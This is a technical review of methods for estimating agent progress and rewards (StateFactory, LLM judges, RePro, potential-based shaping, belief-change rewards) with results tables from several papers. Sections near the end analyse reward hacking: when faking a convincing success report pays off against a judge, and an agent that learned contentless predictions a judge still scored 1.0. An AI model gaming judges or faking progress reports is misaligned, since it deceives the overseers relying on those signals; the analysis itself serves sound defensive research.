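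The goal record may contain only end conditions from the task description, not steps in a plan. A condition stays in the record after the agent has met it, and the model may not add conditions that it deduces along the way. The model may replace a general name with a specific one, such as "potato" with "potato 1" once the agent has found it. These rules should prevent prompted judges from reading the goal differently from one step to the next and from inventing requirements, two faults they are prone to.

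However, the prompt gives contradictory instructions for tasks with several parts. The model must include every part from the start, but it may also add the second part once the agent has finished the first. Suppose the agent has to serve a hot potato and then wash a mug. If the record contains only the potato, the score reaches 1 when the potato is on the table. If the model then adds the mug, whose match to its goal is 0.3 so far, the overall score falls to 0.65 even though nothing has gone wrong.

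### From two records to a score

The program compares the records with cosine similarity, a standard measure for embeddings that is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. For each attribute of a goal object, it finds the attribute of a candidate object whose name is most similar, so "position" can match "location". It then compares the two values. If k is a goal object and i is an object in the current state, the attribute match is

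A(k, i) = mean of sim(goal value, matched value) over the attributes of k

The program multiplies this by the similarity of the objects' names and keeps the best candidate:

rₖ = maxᵢ [sim(nameₖ, nameᵢ) × A(k, i)]

The score is the mean of rₖ over all goal objects. Because of the multiplication, a hot mug gets little credit when the goal is a hot potato.

The table works through the moment after the agent heats the potato. The similarities are made up.

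| | Goal record | State record | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | potato 1 | potato 1 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | Potato 1 is hot | Potato 1 is hot | 1.00 |
| Location | Potato 1 is on the dining table | The agent is holding potato 1 | 0.50 |

The mean attribute similarity is (1.00 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.75, and the name similarity is 1, so their product is also 0.75. Another candidate, the microwave, has a name similarity of 0.3 and an attribute similarity of 0.4, which gives 0.12. The maximum is 0.75, and this is also the score because the potato is the only goal object.

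One step earlier, the log doesn't include the potato's temperature, so the program has to match the goal's temperature with the only recorded attribute, the potato's location. If "Potato 1 is hot" and "The agent is holding potato 1" have a similarity of 0.40, the mean is 0.45. The reward for heating the potato is therefore 0.30.

### What each part contributes

Shen and colleagues replaced the state record with simpler descriptions to see which parts of the method matter. The table gives the EPIC distances, all with gpt-oss-20b as the language model.

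| Description of the state | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Relevant facts as a list of sentences | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Sentences grouped by object | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Objects with separate attributes | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

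Raw text did worse than counting steps, which has a distance of 0.540. About half of the total improvement came from switching to a list of relevant facts. Shen and colleagues credit this to removing distracting text, but the list may also have helped by keeping earlier facts. If the raw version contains only the latest observation, it no longer mentions the potato once the agent reaches the microwave, while the list still does.

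The benefit of more structure depended on the environment. In AlfWorld, the plain list was already nearly as good as the full method, and grouping the sentences by object made it slightly worse. In WebShop, most of the later gain came from separating the attributes, perhaps because a product's colour, size and price all have to match. According to the paper, a single embedding of "blue mug on the table" mixes colour with location, which makes a change of location harder to detect.

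The goal record was a smaller source of error. Replacing it with the final state of the expert's attempt reduced the average distance only from 0.30 to 0.28, and in TextWorld the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.22. Goal interpretation therefore seems to work well on short, explicit instructions like these. The test is weaker evidence about instructions that leave more for the model to infer.

Most of the remaining 0.28 must come from extracting the state, from measuring similarity, or from the labels, which can rise when no goal condition has changed.

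The low distances show that the written state is informative, because StateFactory calculates its score from the two records alone, without access to the log. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that StateAct, a 2025 method that prompts an agent to describe its goal and state at every step, was published without a test of whether the description could replace the history.

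### The same language model as a judge

Writing out the state helps only if the model does it well. The table compares StateFactory with judges that use the same language models.

| Model | Method | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Judge | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |
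| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Judge | 0.368 | 0.394 | 0.376 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.324 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | StateFactory | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | Judge, no reasoning | 0.395 | 0.542 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-14B | Judge, reasoning | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.356 | 0.436 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-14B | StateFactory | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

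At medium effort, StateFactory is clearly better than the judge in AlfWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, by about 0.08 to 0.10, and worse in BlocksWorld and TextWorld. Weighted by number of attempts, the averages are 0.304 for StateFactory and 0.341 for the judge, a slightly larger gap than between the simple averages.

At low effort the overall result is reversed, with 0.36 for StateFactory and 0.324 for the judge. With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory is worse than the judge in every environment and worse overall than counting steps. The paper doesn't report whether Qwen3-14B reasoned in this test, but the judge was more accurate either way. Even a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that did reason reached 0.41 with StateFactory, worse than the 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

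One reason may be that a judge needs only a rough overall impression to give a reasonable score, while StateFactory depends on three long sets of rules at every step. StateFactory also carries its errors into later steps, as any stateful method can.

Shen and colleagues expect StateFactory to improve as language models do, and the trend in their results supports this. But better models could also make better judges. All the models in the comparison date from 2025, and they don't test whether the gap between StateFactory and the judges grows or shrinks with stronger models.

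StateFactory's lead over the judge also depends on the embedding model. Shen and colleagues tried five on the benchmark and used the best in their main results. The other four gave average distances of 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.45. With two of these, StateFactory would have roughly tied with the judge or lost slightly, and with the weakest it would have lost badly. Choosing the embedding model on the same tasks as the final comparison probably makes StateFactory look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

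### Where the noise goes

Shen and colleagues describe StateFactory's signal as continuous. Its scores are almost certainly finer than a judge's round numbers, because a similarity can take far more values. But the paper doesn't report how often the scores move in the wrong direction, and a finer scale can also reflect meaningless differences, as it did for scores based on token probabilities. The formula adds no randomness, so any noise must come from the two records or the similarities.

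The score can fall even when the agent makes progress, because it is based on similarity in meaning rather than the number of actions left. Suppose "on the countertop" has a similarity of 0.70 with "on the dining table", while "in the agent's hand" has 0.50. These numbers are also made up, but the order is plausible because the first two phrases both describe something lying on a surface. The score would then fall by 0.10 when the agent picks up the potato, even though the agent has to pick it up to move it.

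This problem is probably worst in BlocksWorld. In one task, the orange block starts on top of the red block, and the goal is to have the red block on top of the orange one. The two descriptions use the same words in a different order, so their embeddings may be very similar. The agent has to take the stack apart first, which makes the text less like the goal. This could explain why raw text had a distance of 0.88. That corresponds to a correlation of about −0.55, so the scores tended to fall as the agent made progress.

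The choice of embedding model also mattered most in BlocksWorld. Three of the five models gave identical rounded distances in the other four environments, but their distances in BlocksWorld were between 0.43 and 0.54. The best of the five models scored 0.41 there, still worse than the judge's 0.363.

The researchers tested the embedding models on sets of three sentences taken or adapted from StateFactory's records. The first sentence states a fact, the second paraphrases it, and the third contradicts it or describes something else. The model should rate the second sentence as closer to the first than the third is. The model used in the main experiments failed 19% of the time. The weakest model failed 33% of the time. For example, it rated "The tissuebox 1 is on sidetable 1" as closer to "The tissuebox 1 is examined" than a sentence about holding the box under the lamp was. The researchers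 say that accuracy on this test "strictly correlates" with performance, but the correlation comes mostly from the weakest model. The other four models rank in a different order on the two measures.

The ban on plans may be another source of error. To put the red block on the orange one, the expert first lifts the orange block off the red one and puts it on the table. The labels count these two steps as half the task. StateFactory's goal record can't include "nothing is on the red block", so the steps get credit only if they happen to make the description more like the goal. A judge can infer that the agent is uncovering the red block in order to move it.

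The formula also lets two goal objects match the same candidate. If the task is to put two CDs in a safe, the first CD in the safe could match both goal objects, and the agent would get nearly full credit after doing half the work.

Shen and colleagues publish a step-by-step table of one run, in which an agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. The score rises by 0.29 when the agent finds the CD on one desk and by 0.22 when it switches on the lamp on another. At that point, the table marks the condition "cd 1 under desklamp 1" as met, although the CD is still on the first desk. Walking back to the CD adds 0.31, more than finding it did, and picking it up adds only 0.12. The table lists no change to the CD, the lamp or the goal that would explain the 0.31. One run isn't enough to tell how common such jumps are, but it shows that StateFactory doesn't remove them.

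Carrying facts forward can also cause errors, since an object may change while the agent isn't looking. Little changes in the benchmark's simulators unless the agent acts, but a shared file system or a live website can change on its own. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested what happens when notes go out of date. Their agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, while background events locked and unlocked files and announced only which file had changed. In 75 cases, the agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the notes were in its prompt, but in 10 when they weren't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21.

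The same experiment suggests that a correct record isn't enough if a model has to interpret it. When Qwen3-8B chose its actions without reasoning, 49% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. An accurate table of every file's lock and location reduced this to 32%, while the model's own reasoning reduced it to 6%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 40%, 16% and 4%. The experiment measured choices of action rather than progress scores, but a judge that has to answer immediately could ignore a correct record in the same way.

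StateFactory avoids this problem by comparing the records with a formula. But it differs from the judge in several respects at once, including whether the method carries notes forward, whether the goal stays fixed, and whether a language model or a formula produces the score. Asking a reasoning judge to score StateFactory's two records would help separate these effects. If the judge scored them better than the formula did, the structure would be useful and the embedding model would be the weak point.

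All the evidence also comes from closed simulators, so it doesn't show whether explicit records work in the settings where Shen and colleagues say implicit tracking fails. The project page shows StateFactory following real videos, including one of making French toast, but gives no accuracy figures.

### Checking the record

A developer can check a written record for errors before using it. *Beyond Memory* describes a training-free method called Progression of States (PoS), which records objects, their states and the relations between them, along with a confidence and a source for each state and relation. After every update, a separate step checks for entries that contradict the log or each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. The agent corrects the record before choosing its next action.

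PoS also separates what the agent still has to find out from what it still has to do. Opening an empty drawer could therefore count as progress, whereas StateFactory would give it little or no credit.

Instead of a percentage, PoS calculates whether the agent is stuck over the last few steps. For each of the two kinds of unfinished work, it takes P, the share of items that stayed unresolved throughout. It also measures S, the share of steps without progress, and R, how often the relevant facts repeat. The health of the attempt is

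H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

where the outer maximum is over the two kinds of work. If every item is still unresolved and four of the last five steps made no progress, P is 1, S is 0.8 and H is at most 0.2. Looking at several steps together makes the measure less sensitive to one bad assessment, but for household tasks a language model still decides whether each step made progress.

PoS had the best overall performance on all four benchmarks in the paper, including AlfWorld, with each of three language models. The paper evaluates the complete agent and doesn't compare the progress measure with labels, so the results don't show how accurate H is.

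### Training a model to keep the record

If weak models keep poor records, a developer can train them to do better, though the method is then no longer training-free. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to maintain a list of claims about the environment and another to act on it. The acting model receives the goal, the list and the latest observation, but not the full history. Each claim has one of seven certainty labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown", whereas StateFactory stores a single value as if it were certain.

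On three kinds of text games, the version based on Qwen3-4B solved 79.3% of the tasks on average, compared with 74.0% for an agent trained to act from the full history. Training only the acting model and leaving the record-keeping model as it was lowered the average to 56.7%, below the 65.3% that Qwen3-4B achieved without any training. A badly kept record can therefore be worse than none, which is consistent with StateFactory's result with Qwen3-14B. Replacing the seven labels with just "confirmed" and "unknown" reduced the average to 65.3%.

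The labels were still poor probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode, which is still worse than 0.25, although the paper describes it as below that baseline. Part of the problem is the conversion from words to numbers, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about 0. In the early steps, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true, according to the language model that checked them, but the conversion scored them all as almost certainly false.

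*PABU* trains a model to record stages of progress instead of facts about objects, and its results help separate the effect of the record from that of the training data. In AlfWorld, a model with one billion parameters succeeded on 48.5% of tasks after ordinary training on successful attempts. Keeping only the training actions that advanced the task raised this to 80.5%, and replacing the other actions with the next useful one, rather than dropping them, raised it to 84.5%. Using the compact record in place of the full history raised the rate to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read. Most of the gain therefore came from using progress to improve the training examples, and only 5.5 points came from the record.

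Recording progress as stages also means making assumptions about how a task unfolds. Singh and colleagues trained PABU with Qwen3-4B on one kind of text game and tested it on others. It solved only 32.5% of the cooking games, compared with 69.5% for the untrained model. They attribute this to cooking subgoals not progressing linearly. Agent-BRACE solved 69.0%, slightly less than the untrained model.

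### Planning with StateFactory

Shen and colleagues also used StateFactory to guide an agent. The baseline is ReAct, a common method in which a language model writes a short thought and then chooses an action. In the new version, a separate prompt first selects the three most promising actions, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory estimates the state that each would lead to and gives it a reward:

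r = score(next state) − score(current state) − λ × (1 if the action is a repetition, otherwise 0)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent sees the candidates with their rewards and makes the final choice.

| Environment | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% |

The AlfWorld percentages fit 46 and 75 successes in 134 tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the agent with StateFactory's scores also has the penalty, which discourages it from going in circles, and its prompt for selecting candidates contains advice that the baseline's prompt lacks. The ScienceWorld advice is that focusing on the wrong object loses 100 points. The BlocksWorld advice is to free blocked blocks first, and the AlfWorld advice is to avoid loops and containers that turned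 out to be empty. A good shortlist of candidates could improve the agent even if the rewards were random.

The BlocksWorld result also gives reason to doubt that more accurate rewards caused the gains. StateFactory is least accurate there, and less accurate than the judge, yet the agent still improved by eight points. The table doesn't include an agent with the same shortlist and penalty but no scores, or one guided by the judge's scores. Without these comparisons, it shows that the shortlist, penalty and scores together help, but not that better reward estimates are the reason.

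## What happens when an agent acts on the scores or learns from them?

An error in a reward estimate has different effects depending on how the estimate is used. An agent that uses it to decide what to do next may stop too early if it overestimates its progress. A program that picks the highest-scoring of several attempts tends to pick an overrated one. If the estimate is used as a reward in training, the agent can learn whatever behaviour produces the overrating.

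### Acting on one's own estimate

Ma and colleagues tested the first use on 256 shopping tasks from WebShop. Before each action, the agent's own model gave a percentage and a short reason in one call, then chose the action in a second call with this assessment in its prompt. In another version, the prompt for the first call also contained two example attempts with a progress score at every step. The same model had written these scores after seeing the complete attempt and its successful outcome. As a control, they kept the examples but replaced the scores and reasons with random numbers and invented reasons. The table shows the success rates, including those from a similar test with three small models.

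| Agent | No estimate | Own estimate | With hindsight examples | With random scores in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 57.4% | 53.5% | 59.6% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.8% | 36.3% | 47.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.5% | 16.4% | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% | 10.9% | 23.8% | 12.5% |

When asked for an estimate, DeepSeek solved about 10 fewer of the 256 tasks and GPT-5.1 about 17 fewer. The hindsight examples raised both models above their starting points, but so did the examples with random scores. Random scores produced 2.5 points of GPT-5.1's 4.5-point gain, so more than half of that gain may have come from just seeing other attempts. The real scores added about 2 points for each model, or five tasks, a small difference for an experiment with two runs per condition.

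The small models show no consistent pattern. Hindsight examples helped the largest a lot and hurt the middle one. In another control, the researchers gave these models a random percentage at every step and asked them to justify it. Their success rates were 0.8%, 16.4% and 10.2%, within two tasks of the rates with their own estimates, so the estimates were about as useful to these models as random numbers.

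A wrong estimate can do harm, as with the agent that wrongly believed it had selected a product colour. It estimated that it was 80% done, and if that had been true, buying would have been the sensible next step. The estimate also stays in the prompt, so later estimates can build on the mistake. This may explain part of the hindsight version's advantage, because the prompt for its first call included only the task, the current page and the examples, while the direct version's prompt also included its own earlier estimates.

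It may be safer for an agent to write down what it knows than to write down a percentage. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models on visual puzzles and other tasks with a hidden answer, including one where the agent lifts cups to find a red object. Before each action, the agent listed the answers that were still possible, such as "cups 2, 4". Without any training, this improved accuracy in eight of nine settings, by 3.8 points on average.

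But the agents often didn't act on their own lists. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still named several answers, they answered anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task.

The agent did not receive scores from a separate method in either experiment. Shen and colleagues' agent did better with StateFactory's scores, but it also had a shortlist of actions and a penalty for repetition.

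### Choosing the best of several attempts

*AgentProcessBench* tested the second use on web research tasks from GAIA, with eight attempts per task. Each judge gave every attempt an overall verdict and labelled its steps. The table shows how often the chosen attempt was correct under three rules. "Verdict" selects the first attempt that the judge considers successful. "Steps" selects the attempt with the highest share of helpful steps. "Both" uses the verdicts to narrow down the attempts, then the step labels to choose among those left.

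| Judge | Verdict | Steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

The paper's table labels these models as generators, but they appear to be judges that all scored the same set of attempts, because the paper repeats the same results elsewhere under the heading "step evaluator".

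Adding step labels to the verdict improved the results for every judge. The best result was 64.2%, compared with 77.4% for a perfect choice. The percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, so the improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% would be four tasks. Choosing the most common answer among the eight attempts, which needs no judge, gave 49.1% and matched or beat the combined rule for two of the five judges.

The best result also depended on how the judge treated steps that followed from an error. The standard prompt tells the judge to mark later steps as wrong if they depend on an earlier mistake. When the prompt instead told the judge to assess each step independently, the result with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9%, a loss of seven tasks. Gemini lost three tasks, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking gained two. Marking dependent steps as wrong seems to help only if the judge can recognise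 which steps follow from a mistake.

Part of the gap to a perfect choice comes from picking the highest score. Suppose one attempt has a true score of 0.8 and another has 0.6, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The better attempt gets the higher score about 92% of the time. With seven attempts at 0.6 instead of one, the better attempt scores highest only about 71% of the time, because each of the seven has its own chance of being overrated. A worse attempt can be picked only if its error exceeds the better attempt's error by more than 0.2, so any worse attempt that is picked has been overrated relative to the best one.

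The winning score is also too high on average, even though the judge's errors average zero. If eight attempts are equally good, the expected value of the highest score is

true value + 1.42σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In this example, that is 0.14 too high. With 40 attempts, the excess grows to 2.16σ, or 0.22. A developer who reports the winner's score as the agent's progress will therefore exaggerate it, and more so with more attempts.

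Averaging four independent scores per attempt would halve the noise and raise the better attempt's chance of scoring higher from 71% to about 99%. But repeated calls to one model tend to share their errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Selection can still be worthwhile with many candidates. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two judges, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, chose among answers to open-ended medical and science questions using a list of criteria for each question. The chosen answer beat a single unselected answer in all 32 comparisons. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. A larger gpt-oss model gave the final grades, so errors it shared with the judges could have inflated the gains.

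Scores for unfinished answers were less reliable guides. When a beam search used the judges' scores, from 0 to 100, to choose which partial answers to keep, it beat a single ordinary answer in 17 of 24 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, the search did worse every time, scoring 40.5 to 54.8 points compared with 55.1 for the single answer. The smallest search kept only one partial answer at each stage, so it couldn't return to a good answer that the judge had underrated early on.

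### When a wrong score does no lasting harm

Training seems riskier than selection because the agent changes in response to the errors. Potential-based shaping can limit the damage. With the progress score as the potential Φ, it adds this to the environment's reward for a step from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an attempt that passes through states s₀ to s_T, the sum of these additions, discounted by γ, is

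γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the intermediate scores cancel. For example, the score for the state at the microwave is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it takes its next action, and both terms have the same weight after discounting.

If the program always sets the final potential to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every attempt at the same task starts in the same state, so the additions change every attempt's total by the same amount. The attempts keep the ranking they had under the environment's reward, and the best policy stays the same.

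This is true even if Φ is badly wrong. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 whenever the agent stands next to the toaster. With γ set to 1, walking to the toaster adds 0.9 to the agent's reward, and leaving the toaster or ending the attempt there subtracts 0.9. The agent can't gain overall from the judge's mistake, but it may take longer to learn the task because the extra reward comes before the loss.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but not to speed up learning. If a method gives every step the same credit based on the attempt's total, as basic GRPO does, then shaping with a fixed final potential has no effect when γ is 1. The shaping adds the same constant to every total, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. Shaping can speed up learning only if the method gives different steps different credit.

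A stateless judge reads the log rather than the true state, but we can treat the whole log as the state. If the judge always gives the same log the same score, Φ is still a fixed function and the intermediate scores cancel.

### When the scores don't cancel

The cancellation fails if a program asks for a new score each time it needs one. In that case, the microwave state might get 0.45 as the end of one step and 0.35 as the start of the next, leaving an unearned 0.10 in the total. In a 30-step attempt, 29 intermediate states each get two scores. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and γ is 1, the leftover error has a standard deviation of

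σ√(2 × 29) ≈ 0.76

That is close to the difference between success and failure when success is worth 1. Scoring each state once and using the stored number in both places fixes this simply. The individual step rewards remain noisy, but their errors no longer accumulate in the total.

Leftover noise averages out over many attempts if the errors have a mean of zero, but GRPO compares only a small group at a time. If all eight attempts in a group fail and their progress rewards differ only by noise, that noise determines which attempts the agent learns from. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes this worse because it scales even tiny differences up to the size of an ordinary training signal.

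A more serious problem arises when the program keeps the final score to give failed attempts partial credit. The total then includes that score, Φ(s_T), so the agent gets more reward by ending in any state that looks finished to the judge.

We can calculate when this makes faking worthwhile. Suppose an honest agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge gives its successes 1 and its failures 0.4. Another agent always fails but writes such a convincing report that the judge gives it 1. The environment pays 1 for success, and the program multiplies the final score by a weight c. The average totals are

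honest: p(1 + c) + (1 − p) × 0.4c

faking: c

Faking yields a higher expected reward whenever the agent's chance of completing the task, p, is below 0.6c / (1 + 0.6c). This threshold is 37.5% when the weight c is 1 and 5.7% when c is 0.1. A small weight therefore removes the incentive to fake on tasks the agent often completes, but not on tasks where it almost never succeeds, which is where partial credit would be most useful.

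### Scoring an attempt after the outcome is known

Ma and colleagues built a training method, RePro, that keeps the final score but tells the scorer how the attempt ended. After each attempt, the agent's own model reviews the log, its live estimates from before each action and the outcome, and gives each step a new score pₜ. The progress reward for a step is

β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

where β is 0.1. The last step gets no progress reward, so the sum over the attempt is

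β(p_T − p₁)

The review prompt tells the model that the first score should be near 0 and that, after a success, the last should be near 100. A successful attempt therefore gets about 0.1 in total, however the model divides progress among the steps. For a failed attempt, the model has the information that its report of success was false, which may lead it to lower the score. The prompt doesn't set the final score after a failure, so the model can give partial credit but can also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the model put progress at 100% for a Henley T-shirt when the customer had asked for a dress shirt.

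Two other details reduce the incentive to fake progress. The reinforcement learning step credits the text that the agent writes while acting, so it doesn't directly reward a flattering review. The progress reward also can't exceed 0.1, whereas the paper's analysis counts a terminal reward of at least 9 as a success.

The intermediate scores don't cancel completely in RePro. Besides the total reward for the attempt, it uses a discounted sum of future rewards to compare actions taken after identical observations. The discount factor γ is 0.95, but the progress reward is a plain difference in scores, without the γ that the shaping formula includes. An early rise in the score therefore counts for more than the same rise later. This encourages speed, but overrating a middle step can also slightly increase the credit for the actions before it.

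The table shows success rates after training, averaged over ten evaluations late in each run. Every row, including RePro, uses GiGPO, the variant of GRPO that adds this comparison between actions taken after identical observations. The models are Qwen2.5, except for a Qwen3 model on Sokoban.

| Training method | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 3B | WebShop, 7B | AlfWorld, 1.5B | AlfWorld, 7B | Sokoban, 4B |
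|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress estimates | 59.8% | 63.6% | 71.8% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 76.1% |
| Agent writes estimates | 67.2% | 68.2% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 91.4% | 74.1% |
| Same, with a penalty for bad formatting | 63.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% | 88.1% | 97.8% | 79.2% |
| Same, with the live estimate as the step reward | 70.5% | 70.9% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| RePro | 76.1% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 81.6% |

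RePro beat the agents that only wrote estimates by 5.8 to 17.5 points. But in AlfWorld with the 7B model, a simple formatting penalty did as well as RePro, so hindsight scores added nothing measurable there. Using the live estimate as the step reward was much less reliable than RePro. It rewards the agent for writing high numbers, and it lowered the small AlfWorld agent's success rate by almost 13 points.

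Some of RePro's gain comes from a first stage in which the agent imitates successful attempts with hindsight scores from DeepSeek-V4. To measure this, Ma and colleagues trained WebShop agents with the same first stage followed by ordinary GiGPO. At their best evaluations, these agents trailed RePro by 4.7 to 6.6 points, which is the best estimate of what the later progress rewards contributed.

RePro's results don't isolate the effect of the progress reward, β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ). RePro also rewards agreement between the live and hindsight scores, and those rewards can reach 0.5, five times the maximum progress reward. No experiment in the paper removes one type of reward and keeps the other. The agents may have improved because they received better credit for their actions, because they learned to estimate their progress better, or both.

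### Exploiting a judge

A judge can be fooled even when it is given the correct answer. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict what it will observe after an action. In one experiment, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, compared each prediction with the actual observation and gave a reward. This should be easier than judging progress because the judge is given the correct answer.

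In AlfWorld, the agent learned to make predictions with no content. Before moving to a countertop, it predicted that the next observation would describe the countertop's contents "or indicate if there is anything special". The observation listed an apple, a knife, a potato and many other objects, none of which the prediction named. The judge still gave the prediction 1.0, although its prompt allowed that score only if all the important information was present.

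The table shows how often the agents completed their tasks after training with different rewards. The AlfWorld agent was Qwen2.5-7B and the customer-service agent was Qwen3-8B.

| Reward for predictions | AlfWorld | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Judge, any score from 0 to 1 | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| Judge, 0 or 1 only | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Embedding similarity, turned into 0 or 1 | 32.6% | 38.8% |

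Training made the AlfWorld agent much worse when the judge could give partial credit. Exploitation may not be the only cause, because this small model also collapsed with the embedding reward when the researchers left easy examples in its training data. Limiting the judge to scores of 0 or 1 helped in AlfWorld but not in customer service, where the agent started from a stronger model and didn't collapse with either judge.

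A judge that knows the answer can also reward luck. In Sin and colleagues' cup task, suppose the agent has lifted two of four cups and the object could be under either cup 2 or cup 4. An honest list of possible locations names both. A judge that checks the list against the truth gives it 1/2, because half of it is correct. A guess that names only cup 4 gets 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2. The scores therefore give the agent no reason to prefer the honest list, and a lucky guess scores twice as high.

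Sin and colleagues avoid this by calculating the reward from the evidence. The simulator contains the rules of each task, so it can compute the exact probability of every remaining answer. In the cup example, lifting another cup gets a reward of 0 and answering gets −7.42, whether or not the answer is right.

Training with this calculated reward raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points across the nine settings. Training with step rewards from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a judge that saw the hidden answer, raised it by 7.9 points, while training with outcome rewards alone lowered it. The gap between the two gains can't be attributed to the source of the rewards alone, because the judge scored only the agent's stated beliefs, the calculated reward scored its decision to answer or continue, and the two methods used different training algorithms.

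After training with the calculated reward, agents answered while their own lists still named several possibilities on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns with insufficient evidence. The lists weren't consistently more accurate than before, so most of the improvement came from agents acting on their lists. This method needs a simulator that can list every possible answer, which rules out most desktop and web tasks.

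### Rewarding a change in the agent's own belief

If the developer knows the answer but can't calculate exact probabilities, the agent's own probabilities can take their place. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, call their version ΔBelief-RL. They trained small Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions, in which the agent asks yes/no questions to find a secret word. After each reply, the program reads bₜ, the probability that the agent's model assigns to the secret word. The change is

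ΔBeliefₜ = log(bₜ / bₜ₋₁)

If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the log probability rises by log 10, or about 2.3. The agent never writes a score, so it can't raise its reward by writing a higher number.

A small example shows why this can teach an agent to ask good questions. Suppose four words are equally likely and the agent updates its beliefs correctly. A question that splits them into two pairs always raises the probability of the secret word from 1/4 to 1/2, which earns log 2, or 0.69. A question about a single word gets a yes a quarter of the time, which earns log 4, or 1.39. Otherwise, the probability rises only to 1/3, which earns 0.29. The average is 0.56, so the question that halves the list is better, even though guessing a word sometimes earns more.

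Models make mistakes, so their belief in the right word sometimes falls after a reply. Auzina and colleagues replace negative changes in belief (ΔBeliefₜ) with zero because large negative values made training unstable. The reward for a turn is the outcome reward, plus 0.1 × max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0), minus penalties for bad formatting, repeated questions and long games.

With this clipping, the changes no longer cancel. If the probability goes from 0.01 to 0.1, back to 0.01 and up to 0.1 again, the agent earns a reward of 2.3 twice for one real advance. An agent could in principle exploit this by asking questions that make its belief rise and fall. The paper doesn't report that this happened. Repeated questions became rarer during training, and did so faster than with outcome rewards alone.

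A weight of 0.1 on the belief reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 or above. Changes in log probability have no upper limit, so with a large weight they can overwhelm the reward for finding the word.

The table shows how often the agents found the secret word within 20 turns. All the trained agents started from a model that had first imitated example games.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
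|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Plus outcome rewards | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Plus outcome and belief rewards | 24.8% | 33.7% |

For comparison, the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 found 14.4% of the words without special training. The small agents also improved on tasks they hadn't trained on. In a murder mystery with five suspects, belief rewards added 24.5 and 28.5 points over outcome rewards alone, and in a customer-service simulation they added 5.1 and 11.1 points.

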